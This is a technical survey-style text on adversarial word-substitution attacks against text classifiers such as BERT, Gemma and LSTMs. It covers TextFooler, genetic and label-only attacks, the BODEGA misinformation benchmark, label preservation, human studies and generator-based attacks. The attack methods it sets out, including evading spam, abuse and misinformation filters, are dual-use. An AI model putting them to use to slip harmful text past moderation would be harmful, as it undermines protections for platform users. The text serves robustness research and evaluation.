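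Jin and colleagues found that the number of queries their attack, TextFooler, used rose almost in proportion to the length of the text. Against BERT, it averaged 166 queries for Rotten Tomatoes sentences of 20 words, 827 for Yelp reviews of 152 words, and 1,134 for IMDb reviews of 215 words. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp. The accuracy of a CNN trained on IMDb fell from 89.2% to zero, although the attack changed only 3.5% of the words.

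Jin and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to measure each one's effect. When they chose words at random but changed the same share of them, BERT had 68.3% accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The scores therefore help the attacker a great deal in choosing which words to change. Removing the sentence-similarity check lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2% and the average number of queries from 166 to 131. It also allowed worse replacements. In one sentence about animated faces, "expressive" became "diction" without the check and "affective" with it.

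TextFooler's results look much stronger than HotFlip's 2%, even though TextFooler has less access to the target model. On Rotten Tomatoes, it reduced a CNN's accuracy from 78.0% to 2.8% by changing 14.3% of the words, or about three in a 20-word sentence. HotFlip changed at most two words and required closer synonyms. The two experiments used different embeddings and test data, so they don't isolate the effect of these limits, but they suggest that looser limits can more than make up for not having the model's weights.

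Other attacks use the same scores differently. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports that its attack leaves classifiers with 15% lower accuracy on average than TextFooler does, while changing 14% fewer words. It also reports that some of the replacements are not synonyms and that the queries for each word slow the attack.

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) uses the model's scores to estimate something like a gradient. The attacker tries a few replacements for a word and measures how much each one changes the score relative to its distance from the original embedding. The attacker then adds these measurements to get a direction, moves along it, and picks the nearest word. Access to scores can therefore partly replace access to the weights, but the attacker still has to round the result to a real word.

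### Attacks that see only the label

Without scores, TextFooler can't rank the words. Replacing one word at a time gives no sign of progress either, until the label suddenly changes.

Label-only attacks therefore often start by replacing many words at random until the target mislabels the text. The attacker then tries to bring the text closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. Suppose an attacker has changed all ten replaceable words in the restaurant review and the target now mislabels it. The attacker restores one word and submits the review again, keeping the original word if the label is still wrong and putting the replacement back if it isn't. Repeating this for each word takes ten queries and might leave three changed words.

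The outcome depends on the order in which the attacker restores the words, and the first random version may already be far from the original meaning. *TextHacker* uses the results of earlier queries to guide the search. It keeps a weight for every candidate replacement at every position, starting at zero, and updates these weights during the search to estimate which replacements matter. The attacker then looks for better versions among texts that differ from the current one in only a few words. A long series of labels can therefore provide some of the information that TextFooler gets directly from scores. An attacker can also get scores from a surrogate model.

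### Eight attacks on misinformation classifiers

BODEGA, the benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues, compares eight attacks on the same texts and target models. Its four tasks are to recognise news articles from highly partisan outlets, sentences that contain propaganda techniques, claims that contradict Wikipedia evidence, and Twitter threads that start with a rumour. Each task has about 400 test texts. The targets are an LSTM that reads in both directions, BERT, and two versions of Google's Gemma language model, with 2 billion and 7 billion weights. Przybyła and colleagues trained each target on the tasks.

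They do not set a fixed limit on how much the attacker may change. Instead, each adversarial example gets a score between 0 and 1, which is the product of three numbers. The first is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 if it doesn't. The second is an estimate of how similar the two texts are in meaning, from a language model called BLEURT. The third measures how similar they are in spelling:

1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the longer text)

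An edit adds, removes or replaces one character. Changing "The soup was awful." to "The soup was lousy." takes five edits in a text of 19 characters, so the spelling similarity is 0.74. If BLEURT gave the pair a similarity of 0.90 and the label changed, the final score would be 0.67. The same five edits in a review of 1,000 characters would give a spelling similarity of 0.995, so this part of the score penalises replacing one word much less in a long text.

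The table gives results for six of the eight attacks, averaged over the four targets. "Changed" is the share of texts for which the target's label changed. Unlike the usual success rate, it includes texts that the target had misclassified before the attack.

| Attack | How it changes the text | News: changed | News: score | News: queries | Propaganda: changed | Propaganda: score | Propaganda: queries |
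|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | BERT suggests replacements | 90% | 0.56 | 910 | 72% | 0.46 | 76 |
| Genetic | Combines and alters a population of texts | 81% | 0.38 | 1,741 | 84% | 0.49 | 887 |
| TextFooler | Replaces words with synonyms | 77% | 0.34 | 793 | 72% | 0.41 | 62 |
| BAE | BERT suggests replacements and insertions | 60% | 0.36 | 589 | 21% | 0.14 | 33 |
| DeepWordBug | Changes characters | 33% | 0.25 | 391 | 26% | 0.20 | 27 |
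| SCPN | Paraphrases the whole text | 82% | 0.00 | 12 | 54% | 0.11 | 12 |

SCPN changed the classifier's label for 82% of news articles with only 12 queries each, but its average score rounds to zero because little of the original text remained. A high success rate therefore means little unless the researcher also measures how much the text changed. BERT-ATTACK had the best score on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, propaganda sentences, Genetic did slightly better but needed more than eleven times as many queries.

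BERT-ATTACK and BAE have similar designs, yet BERT-ATTACK changed the label of 72% of propaganda sentences and BAE only 21%. Przybyła and colleagues attribute the gap to smaller differences in implementation. A developer who had tested only BAE could have concluded that these classifiers were fairly robust.

Larger models were not consistently safer. The LSTM was the most vulnerable target overall, but BERT resisted attack better than both Gemma models on three of the four tasks. In fact-checking, the best attack on the larger Gemma model scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. Differences in training, as well as size, may explain these results. Przybyła and colleagues adjusted all of BERT's weights but trained Gemma with a method that uses fewer resources, adding a small number of trainable weights and storing the rest at lower precision.

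Automatic similarity scores also don't reflect some changes in meaning. Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the highest-scoring examples that BERT-ATTACK produced against the LSTM, and judged that 17.5% changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply. In one fact-checking example, the attack changed the year of a film from 1986 to 1987. The share of such changes may well be higher among lower-scoring examples.

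BODEGA also lets the attacker use the training data and a description of the target's architecture, but none of these eight attacks needs them. Seven rely on the target's scores, and the eighth, SCPN, doesn't use them to guide its paraphrasing. The results therefore show what an attacker can do with scores and unlimited queries, but not how much the training data or architecture description would help. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that social media platforms currently offer neither scores nor unlimited queries.

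### A genetic algorithm with score access

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a newer attack called GAversary. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of possible solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Each solution is a list of word replacements, such as "replace word 2 with 'broth' and word 4 with 'lousy'".

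The attacker begins with a population of texts that each contain up to five random replacements, and uses the target's scores to measure how close each text is to changing the label. Closer texts are more likely to become parents, and each new text inherits a random mixture of its parents' replacements. The attacker then changes another random word that is not a stop word. Candidate replacements come from GloVe embeddings and depend on up to four words on either side. The attacker keeps the candidate that moves the target furthest towards a mistake.

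GAversary keeps a population of candidates, whereas TextFooler fixes one replacement before trying the next. A replacement that has little effect by itself can therefore survive in GAversary's population and later combine with another. GAversary also has no part-of-speech or sentence-similarity check, which allows more replacements but makes poor ones more likely.

Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, an attack that uses gradients to rank words. The table shows accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes.

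| Target | Before attack | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% |
| LSTM | 77.9% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| BERT | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |

GAversary was the strongest of the three attacks on every target, but it also changed the most words. On the CNN, it changed 21.4% of the words on average, compared with 12.9% for BAE and 13.7% for A2T. It sent 92 queries per review, while BAE sent 59 and A2T sent 16. A2T sent so few partly because it had access to the target's weights.

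GAversary made more queries than BAE but was sometimes faster. On a subset of the reviews, it took 66 seconds against the CNN, while BAE took 666. Against BERT, it was about 4% slower than BAE. Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary for testing a model's weaknesses when effectiveness matters more than natural wording. The paper gives the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the published code.

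Some of the adversarial examples are close to the originals. In a sentence about the director M. Night Shyamalan, GAversary replaced "mr" with "mister" and "undone" with "conquered". In another, it replaced "the" with "per", a mistake that Singh and colleagues saw several times. The average similarity score on the CNN was 0.83, slightly below BAE's 0.85, although GAversary had changed many more words. The small difference suggests that the similarity measure doesn't reflect all the damage.

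The comparison also leaves out stronger attacks. BAE had already done poorly on BODEGA's propaganda task, and Singh and colleagues did not test TextFooler. In 2019, Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on the same film-review dataset. It reduced a CNN's accuracy to 2.8% and BERT's to 11.5%, changing 14.3% and 16.7% of the words. It used 123 and 166 queries, more than GAversary's 92 and 133. The models and test samples were not identical, but these results give little reason to think that GAversary is stronger than TextFooler.

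GAversary was much less effective on AG News, a dataset of news items in four categories. It lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, a success rate of 23%, compared with 77% on film reviews. TextFooler had reduced BERT's accuracy to 12.5% on the same dataset seven years earlier, so GAversary's weaker result does not show that news classifiers are safe from word substitution.

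## Keeping the sentiment of the changed review

Replacing "awful" with "superb" may change a sentiment classifier's output without causing an error. A changed review is an adversarial example only if people still give it the original label, a condition called label preservation. Xu and colleagues call it one of the main challenges in generating adversarial text, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that few of the attacks they surveyed took it into account.

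Let h(x) be the label that people give to a text x. An adversarial example x′ made from a text with the label y must satisfy

f(x′) ≠ y  and  h(x′) = y

Suppose an attack changes the classifier's output on 80 of 100 correctly classified reviews, but readers keep the original label for only 60 of those 80. The reported success rate is 80%, although the classifier made only 60 mistakes. It was right about the other 20 because the attack had changed their sentiment.

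### Why pictures keep their labels

Image researchers use a distance limit in place of h. This assumes that pictures a small distance apart look the same, and that pictures that look the same have the same label. Both assumptions are reasonable at the usual limits. A shift of eight brightness levels is hard to see, and a picture that still looks like a panda still shows a panda. An image attack that stays within the limit therefore needs almost no extra work to preserve the label.

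A word-level attacker can't make a smaller change than replacing or adding one word, and the argument already fails for changes of that size:

- "The soup was good." becomes "The soup was tolerable."
- "The soup was good." becomes "The soup was not good."
- "The soup was great." becomes "The soup was awful."

Adding "not" or replacing "great" with "awful" reverses a review's sentiment. "Tolerable" is borderline, since some readers would take it as faint praise and others as a complaint.

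Which premise fails depends on what "look the same" means for text. If it means having nearly the same words, all three pairs look the same, but not every pair shares a label. If it means having the same meaning, texts that look the same do share a sentiment, but changing one word may change the meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) makes a similar distinction between attacks that aim to be visually imperceptible and attacks that aim to preserve meaning. The image argument requires the changed text to look the same in both senses. It works best for small spelling mistakes, such as "awfull", because readers can easily recover the original word.

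### Four criteria for an adversarial review

*Elephant in the Room*, an earlier paper by the same team as Xu and colleagues, gives four criteria for a good adversarial example in text:

1. It fools the target model.
2. It is similar to the original.
3. It reads fluently.
4. It keeps its original label.

Image researchers normally need only the first two, since a small change to the pixels won't make a picture incoherent or turn a panda into another animal. Without label preservation, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial, because the attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful".

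*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different set of constraints. The altered text should keep its meaning, add no grammatical errors, share most of its characters with the original and not make readers suspicious. The paper has no separate rule about the label, because a text that keeps its meaning normally keeps its label. One exception it gives is the task of telling modern English from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer.

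Keeping a review's meaning is a stricter condition than keeping its sentiment. "The soup was good" and "The soup was superb" mean different things, but both are positive. A study that requires the same meaning will therefore reject some valid adversarial examples, and the same attack can have quite different success rates under the two conditions.

### Automatic measures and antonyms

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that researchers use automatic measures because asking people about every altered text is slow and expensive. An attack may also need to check thousands of candidate texts while it runs. *Elephant in the Room* offers automatic measures for its first three criteria but argues that only people can judge whether the label has changed.

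**Word overlap.** BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the words and short word sequences that two texts share. "The soup was excellent." and "The soup was awful." overlap equally with "The soup was good." because each replaces one word. Adding "not" can even score higher than using a synonym. Counting the full stop as a token, "The soup was not good." shares five of its six tokens with the original (83%), while "The soup was excellent." shares four of its five (80%).

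**Fluency.** *Elephant in the Room* scores a sentence s with XLNet, a pretrained language model:

fluency(s) = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

P(s) is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence, and |s| is its length. Long sentences have lower probabilities because they contain more words, and the denominator partly corrects for this. The measure is the difference between the scores of the altered and original texts. It can't detect a reversed sentiment, because "The soup was awful" is as fluent as "The soup was great."

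Fluency scores can also be high for incoherent text. In one test of DeepFool, an image attack adapted to text, the altered reviews had a BLEU score of only 2.9 out of 100, yet XLNet rated them slightly more fluent than the originals. *Elephant in the Room* describes DeepFool's output as incoherent. The paper first tried measuring fluency with a version of BERT trained to recognise acceptable English, but that model also rated jumbled sentences as very acceptable.

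TextFooler compares the sentence embeddings of two texts using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which should detect a change in meaning even when most of the words stay the same. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this on news items that TextFooler had attacked. They replaced between one and ten of the words at the positions TextFooler had changed, using synonyms, antonyms or random words. The similarity scores for antonyms closely followed those for synonyms. Even random common words usually left the score above about 0.80, while many attacks set the minimum score at around 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee's explanation is that most sentence encoders have not learned to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

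Ordinary word embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, so opposites can end up close together. Xu and colleagues give "cheap" and "pricey" as an example. Counter-fitting uses dictionaries to adjust the embeddings, moving synonyms together and antonyms apart. TextFooler finds its candidate words in a table of counter-fitted embeddings.

Chiang and Lee measured how well similarity in this table separates suitable synonyms from other replacements. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

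| Suitable synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms for another sense of the word | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Counter-fitting therefore handles listed antonyms, although the test may overstate how well, because Chiang and Lee took their antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that researchers also use for counter-fitting. The embeddings are much worse at excluding words with the wrong sense. They also tend to rank another form of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", above a real synonym. Because they compare only individual words, they offer no protection against an added "not".

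### Whether synonym attacks use synonyms

Chiang and Lee also examined the replacements themselves. They began with PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS combines the lists. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" is a suitable replacement. PWWS may also use "urge", which matches another sense of "recommend".

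PWWS replaced 26,600 words across 4,140 adversarial examples against a BERT news classifier. Only about 20% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, while 75% were synonyms for a different sense and about 4% were other forms of the same word. PWWS had a success rate of 57%, which Chiang and Lee find unsurprising given the quality of its replacements.

They then looked at the candidates available to other attacks. For each word that TextFooler had changed, they collected 30 possible replacements from counter-fitted embeddings and from BERT, which can predict words from their context. The table shows the average number of each type in a list of 30.

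| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

BERT's lists contain few antonyms, at most about one for every eleven lists. But a greedy attack picks the word that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and that will often be a word that reverses the sentiment. Antonyms can therefore turn up in a large share of the successful attacks.

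These results concern whether the replacements are synonyms, which is a narrower question than whether the text keeps its label. WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the "other words", though they describe most of them as unrelated to the original. A poor synonym may also leave the label intact. "I highly urge it" is bad English, but most readers would probably still take it as praise. The main experiments used news topics, and a report about a football match is still about sport after several odd replacements. Researchers have to ask readers whether the sentiment survives.

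### Stricter limits and a weaker attack

Morris and colleagues had people rate reviews altered by TextFooler and by a genetic attack. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten ratings per example through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers saw both versions of a text and rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

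Morris and colleagues required an average of 4, but TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. They argue that earlier studies got better results partly because those studies asked judges whether the two texts were "similar". People tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ. On average, only about five of the ten judges chose the most common answer.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set the attack's limits. People rated pairs of words and then pairs of passages, and the researchers chose the similarity thresholds at which raters generally agreed that the meaning was the same. These were 0.9 for words and 0.98 for passages. The researchers added the thresholds and a grammar checker, LanguageTool, to TextFooler and attacked BERT classifiers again.

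| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Most of the fall came from the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the success rate on IMDb rose from 13.9% to 87.1%. Removing only the sentence limit raised it to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 15.0%.

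A more thorough search raised the success rate only slightly. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler's greedy search succeeded 10.6% of the time using 27 queries per review, while a genetic algorithm with the same strict limits succeeded 12.0% of the time using about 4,400. This suggests that few successful replacements were left to find within the limits. Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, but they leave open how robust BERT would be to good paraphrases of whole sentences.

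Neither set of success rates measures exactly how often TextFooler fools a classifier while keeping the review's sentiment. With the original limits, a change from "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals" counted as a success, although it turns praise into criticism. With the strict limits, the attack failed on a negative review that called a film "passable". The original attack had replaced this word with "presentable", which probably leaves the review negative. The true rate is therefore likely to lie between the two figures.

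Some very small changes did pass the strict limits. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." as negative, but labelled it positive when the attack replaced "film" with "films", which wouldn't change the sentiment for any reader.

Chiang and Lee noticed that the stricter attack often relied on other forms of the same word, many of them ungrammatical. The grammar checker, LanguageTool, didn't stop them. When Chiang and Lee introduced an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct texts, it reported only 0.97 errors per text. Morris and colleagues' figure of zero new grammatical errors therefore means none that LanguageTool could detect.

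### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, carried out a larger study of nine word-level attacks. They attacked classifiers trained on IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, and selected texts of up to 50 words. Each of the 378 participants first read five altered texts and five unaltered ones, but never two versions of the same text. Participants labelled each text positive or negative and said whether they thought a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

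The BAE, BERT-ATTACK and CLARE attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the context. PSO, FGA and IGA use evolutionary search, while PWWS, TextFooler and Kuleshov use greedy search.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
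| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that readers gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original. But readers also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. For TextFooler the difference is only three points, which is not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict Morris and colleagues' finding that TextFooler often changes the meaning, because a review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly positive or negative.

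The results for BAE and CLARE are close to the 50% that readers would get by guessing. Part of the reason may be that both attacks use language models to choose replacement words, and "great" and "awful" fit equally well into "The soup was ___." The figures don't separate reviews whose sentiment was reversed from those that became too confusing to label, because readers had to choose positive or negative. *Elephant in the Room* also let the readers in its crowd study answer "cannot tell", and concluded that the attacks it tested in a way "cheat" by reversing the sentiment to fool the classifier.

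BAE raised less suspicion than most attacks but was among the worst at keeping the original label, while TextFooler usually kept the label but made readers suspicious 61.5% of the time. When readers thought a computer had altered a text, they identified 45% of the changed words. Changing more words made readers more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they gave the original label. The study included equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts where possible, with up to 40% of the words changed, so a real attack that changes fewer words might raise less suspicion.

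### Attackers who can leave visible changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that text which readers misunderstand or find unnatural is not a relevant threat. Hate speech fails if nobody sees it as hateful, and strange wording may make readers suspicious of a phishing email. On this view, the 60% of altered texts that raised suspicion are mostly failed attacks.

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao et al., 2022) challenges the idea that readers must not notice the change, and introduces Advbench, a benchmark intended to make this research more practical. A spammer, for example, needs readers to understand the offer, but doesn't need them to believe the message is unaltered. Readers never see the original, so they can't compare the two.

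Other attackers have similar aims. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes people who alter abusive posts to get them past a platform's filters. The insult still works if its target can read it. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) limits such attacks to changes that leave the text legible, and studies changes to spelling and spacing, as in "Adversarial attacs rae harmless". Morris and colleagues mention illegal copies of documents, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and don't mind.

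The attacker's purpose determines whether readers' suspicion matters. Someone who plants fake restaurant reviews needs readers to trust the reviews, so odd wording is a problem. Developers who only want training examples can accept unnatural text, as Zhang and colleagues allow, but they still need the right label.

This changes the definition of an adversarial example. The example must always fool the model and keep its true label, but only some attackers also need it to be fluent and similar to the original. A spammer can use any text that carries the offer and passes the filter, however far it is from the original message. Most experiments allow only near-copies of one text, which are a small part of the spammer's perturbation set. A classifier may therefore have high accuracy under attack in these experiments but much lower accuracy against a spammer who rewrites the whole message.

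### When the meaning changes and the classifier misses it

A classifier can also make the opposite error by keeping its output when a small change has reversed the correct label (h(x′) ≠ y but f(x′) = y). The table shows the four possible results of changing an originally negative review.

| | Classifier still says negative | Classifier now says positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Readers still say negative** | Correct | Adversarial example |
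| **Readers now say positive** | Opposite error | Correct |

Researchers can test for the opposite error by making changes that an ordinary attack should avoid. An antonym test replaces "great" with "awful", and a negation test adds or removes "not". A contrast set pairs original texts with versions that people have edited slightly to change the correct label. A classifier that relies on the word "good" and ignores "not" would label "The soup was good." correctly but "The soup was not good." incorrectly. An attack that uses only synonyms would not reveal this weakness.

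Sentence encoders make a similar mistake when they give high similarity scores to texts with opposite meanings. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* attacks the encoders directly. Chiang and Lee describe the attack as replacing words with antonyms while trying to keep the encoder's similarity score as high as possible. If a researcher uses such an encoder to check whether a changed text keeps its label, the encoder's own errors may therefore distort the result.

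A classifier can resist small changes to a review and still be unreliable. One that labels every review positive will never change its answer under attack, but it will also miss every change from praise to criticism. Training a classifier to ignore small changes can make it more likely to miss these reversals, especially if the training examples include reviews whose sentiment was reversed but whose labels were not updated.

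## Generators trained against the target model

HotFlip and TextFooler run a new search for every review. A generator first learns from many reviews which changes make the target model misclassify them, and can then rewrite a new review without searching. In 2021, Xu and colleagues adapted this approach to sentiment classifiers from AdvGAN, which Xiao and colleagues developed for images.

### How AdvGAN alters a picture

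AdvGAN takes a picture x and outputs a change for every pixel value, G(x). The altered picture x + G(x) then goes to the target model and to a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered pictures from real ones. Training adjusts the generator to lower the sum

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

where α and β set the relative importance of the parts. L_adv is low when the target outputs the wrong class that the attacker wants. L_GAN is low when the discriminator mistakes the altered picture for a real one. L_hinge is zero while the overall size of the change stays below a chosen limit, and grows with any excess.

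Xiao and colleagues tested how much each part of the loss contributes, using handwritten digits and the same pixel limit each time. The full loss gave an attack success rate of 98.3%, which fell to 91.1% without the discriminator. A simpler loss, which had no discriminator and penalized every change instead of only the excess over a threshold, gave 86.2%.

The trained generator altered 1,000 pictures in less than 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that optimises each picture separately took more than three hours. In another test, 50 people chose the more realistic photograph from pairs of originals and altered versions. They picked the altered version 49.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

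AdvGAN can learn because every step from the generator's weights to the target's loss is smooth. A small change in a weight slightly changes the pixels, which in turn slightly change the loss, so the gradient passes back through the target model and the image to the generator.

### Choosing a word without losing the gradient

A text generator computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then selects one. Suppose it gives "good" a probability of 0.6, "decent" 0.3 and "ginkgo" 0.1, and outputs the most likely word, "good". If training raises "decent" from 0.30 to 0.31, the output is still "good", so the target's loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. At the point where "decent" overtakes "good", the output changes abruptly and there is no gradient. Either way, there is no gradient that can be used to improve the generator.

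Xu and colleagues solve this with Gumbel-softmax, a method that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It replaces the choice of one word with a share for every word:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Here πᵢ is the probability of word i, gᵢ is random noise, and τ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the shares concentrate on one word. With the noise set to zero, the formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 0.1, the power is 10. Since 0.6¹⁰ is 1,024 times as large as 0.3¹⁰, "good" gets a share of about 0.999.

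The target model can't look up a mixture of words in its embedding table, so Xu and colleagues multiply the shares by the table, which gives a weighted average of the embeddings. The next table uses the two-dimensional embeddings from the earlier rounding example, in which "good" is (1.0, 0.2), "decent" is (0.7, 0.4) and "ginkgo" is (−1.0, 1.5).

| Temperature | "good" | "decent" | "ginkgo" | Embedding that the target receives |
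|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | (0.71, 0.39) |
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | (0.90, 0.27) |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | (1.00, 0.20) |

At a temperature of 1, the average embedding is almost exactly that of "decent", although the generator scored "good" highest. At 0.1, the target receives an embedding very close to that of "good". A small change in the generator's weights still moves this embedding slightly, so the gradient can pass from the target's loss back to the generator.

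The noise lets the generator try other words. Over many draws of noise, "good" will have the largest share 60% of the time, "decent" 30% and "ginkgo" 10%. For example, noise values of −0.3, 0.9 and 0.1 give "decent" a share of 0.994 at the same low temperature.

A low temperature also makes training less stable. A word's share y changes with its log-probability at the rate y(1 − y)/τ, where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the rate is about 0.01 when the share is 0.999, but 2.5 when two words are tied at 0.5, so the gradients are tiny for most samples and large for a few. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Xu and colleagues tried several values and found that 0.1 worked best.

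### One generator and two copies of the classifier

The generator is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Xu and colleagues first trained it to copy Yelp reviews until its copies were nearly perfect, with a BLEU score of 97.7 out of 100. They had also tried a generator trained on paraphrases, but it did poorly on Yelp reviews.

They then connected the generator to two copies of a trained sentiment classifier. The generator learns to fool the first copy, which stays frozen, while the second copy learns to classify the generator's examples correctly. Training alternates between one attack step, which changes the generator, and two defence steps, which change the second copy and the generator. Xu and colleagues left out the second copy to measure the attack alone.

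In the attack step, three losses pull the generator in different directions. Let x be the original review, y its label and x* the generator's version:

- L_adv = log p(y | x*), the log-probability that the frozen classifier gives to the correct label. It is the classifier's usual loss with the sign reversed.
- L_s2s = −log p(x | x), the cost of failing to reproduce the original words.
- L_sem = cos(e, e*), the cosine similarity between the average word embeddings of the two reviews.

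The total loss is

L = λ₁ (λ₂ L_s2s + (1 − λ₂) L_sem) + (1 − λ₁) L_adv

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights between 0 and 1. A larger λ₁ makes the generator copy more and attack less.

The printed formula for L_sem seems to be missing a minus sign. Xu and colleagues describe the term as promoting similarity, but training lowers the total loss, and lowering the cosine similarity between two texts would push them apart. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the sign in the published code.

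Even with the right sign, L_sem does little to prevent a reversal of sentiment. In a 20-word review, each word contributes only a twentieth of the average embedding, and replacing one with an antonym that has a similar embedding hardly changes the average.

### Attacks that work in only one direction

The basic generator reduced an LSTM's accuracy to 66.0%, but almost all the errors were on negative reviews. The LSTM correctly classified 99.8% of positive reviews but only 28.4% of negative ones. Xu and colleagues think the generator learned to put positive words into every review because this was easier than learning to shift sentiment in both directions. They saw a similar bias in FGSM and DeepFool.

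To correct this, they calculated L_adv separately for each class and used only the larger value. If the average is −0.02 for the positive reviews in a batch and −2.50 for the negative ones, the loss is −0.02, and the generator can lower it only by fooling the classifier on more of the positive reviews. With this balanced loss, accuracy was 72.3% on positive reviews and 78.8% on negative ones.

A single overall figure can hide such a bias, as can testing attacks in only one direction. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) looks for phrases that fool a classifier whatever text they accompany. It gives results for a retrained film-review classifier under attacks that turn negative predictions positive. These results alone don't show how well the classifier resists attacks in the other direction.

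### Keeping the sentiment of generated reviews

The balanced generator had a more serious problem. Most of the reviews in a small sample of its output had become too unclear to be valid adversarial examples. Two annotators agreed with the original sentiment in only 12% of cases, judged it reversed in 8%, and could not tell in the other 80%.

Xu and colleagues added label smoothing because the generator tended to make the classifier very confident in the wrong label. L_adv encourages this, since it keeps falling as the correct label's probability approaches zero. Label smoothing gives the generator a less extreme goal:

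smoothed label = (1 − α) · y + α / K

K is the number of classes, and α sets the amount of smoothing. With two classes and α = 0.8, a target of 1 for "positive" becomes 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the 0 for "negative" becomes 0.4. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.6. At 0.99 the loss is nearly three times as high, so training discourages the generator from pushing the probability far past the point where the label changes.

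They also used counter-fitted embeddings, which move antonyms apart, and then a copy mask. The mask lets the generator rewrite only the words that the LSTM classifier weights most heavily. If "awful" ranks first in "The soup was awful", a mask with one open position lets the generator replace only "awful".

The table shows results on the development set. The BLEU scores measure how much the wording of the examples that fooled the classifier overlaps with the original. The annotators did not rate the basic version.

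| Generator | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews | BLEU | Sentiment kept | Can't tell | Sentiment reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99.8% | 28.4% | 55.3 | — | — | — |
| Balanced loss | 72.3% | 78.8% | 65.9 | 12% | 80% | 8% |
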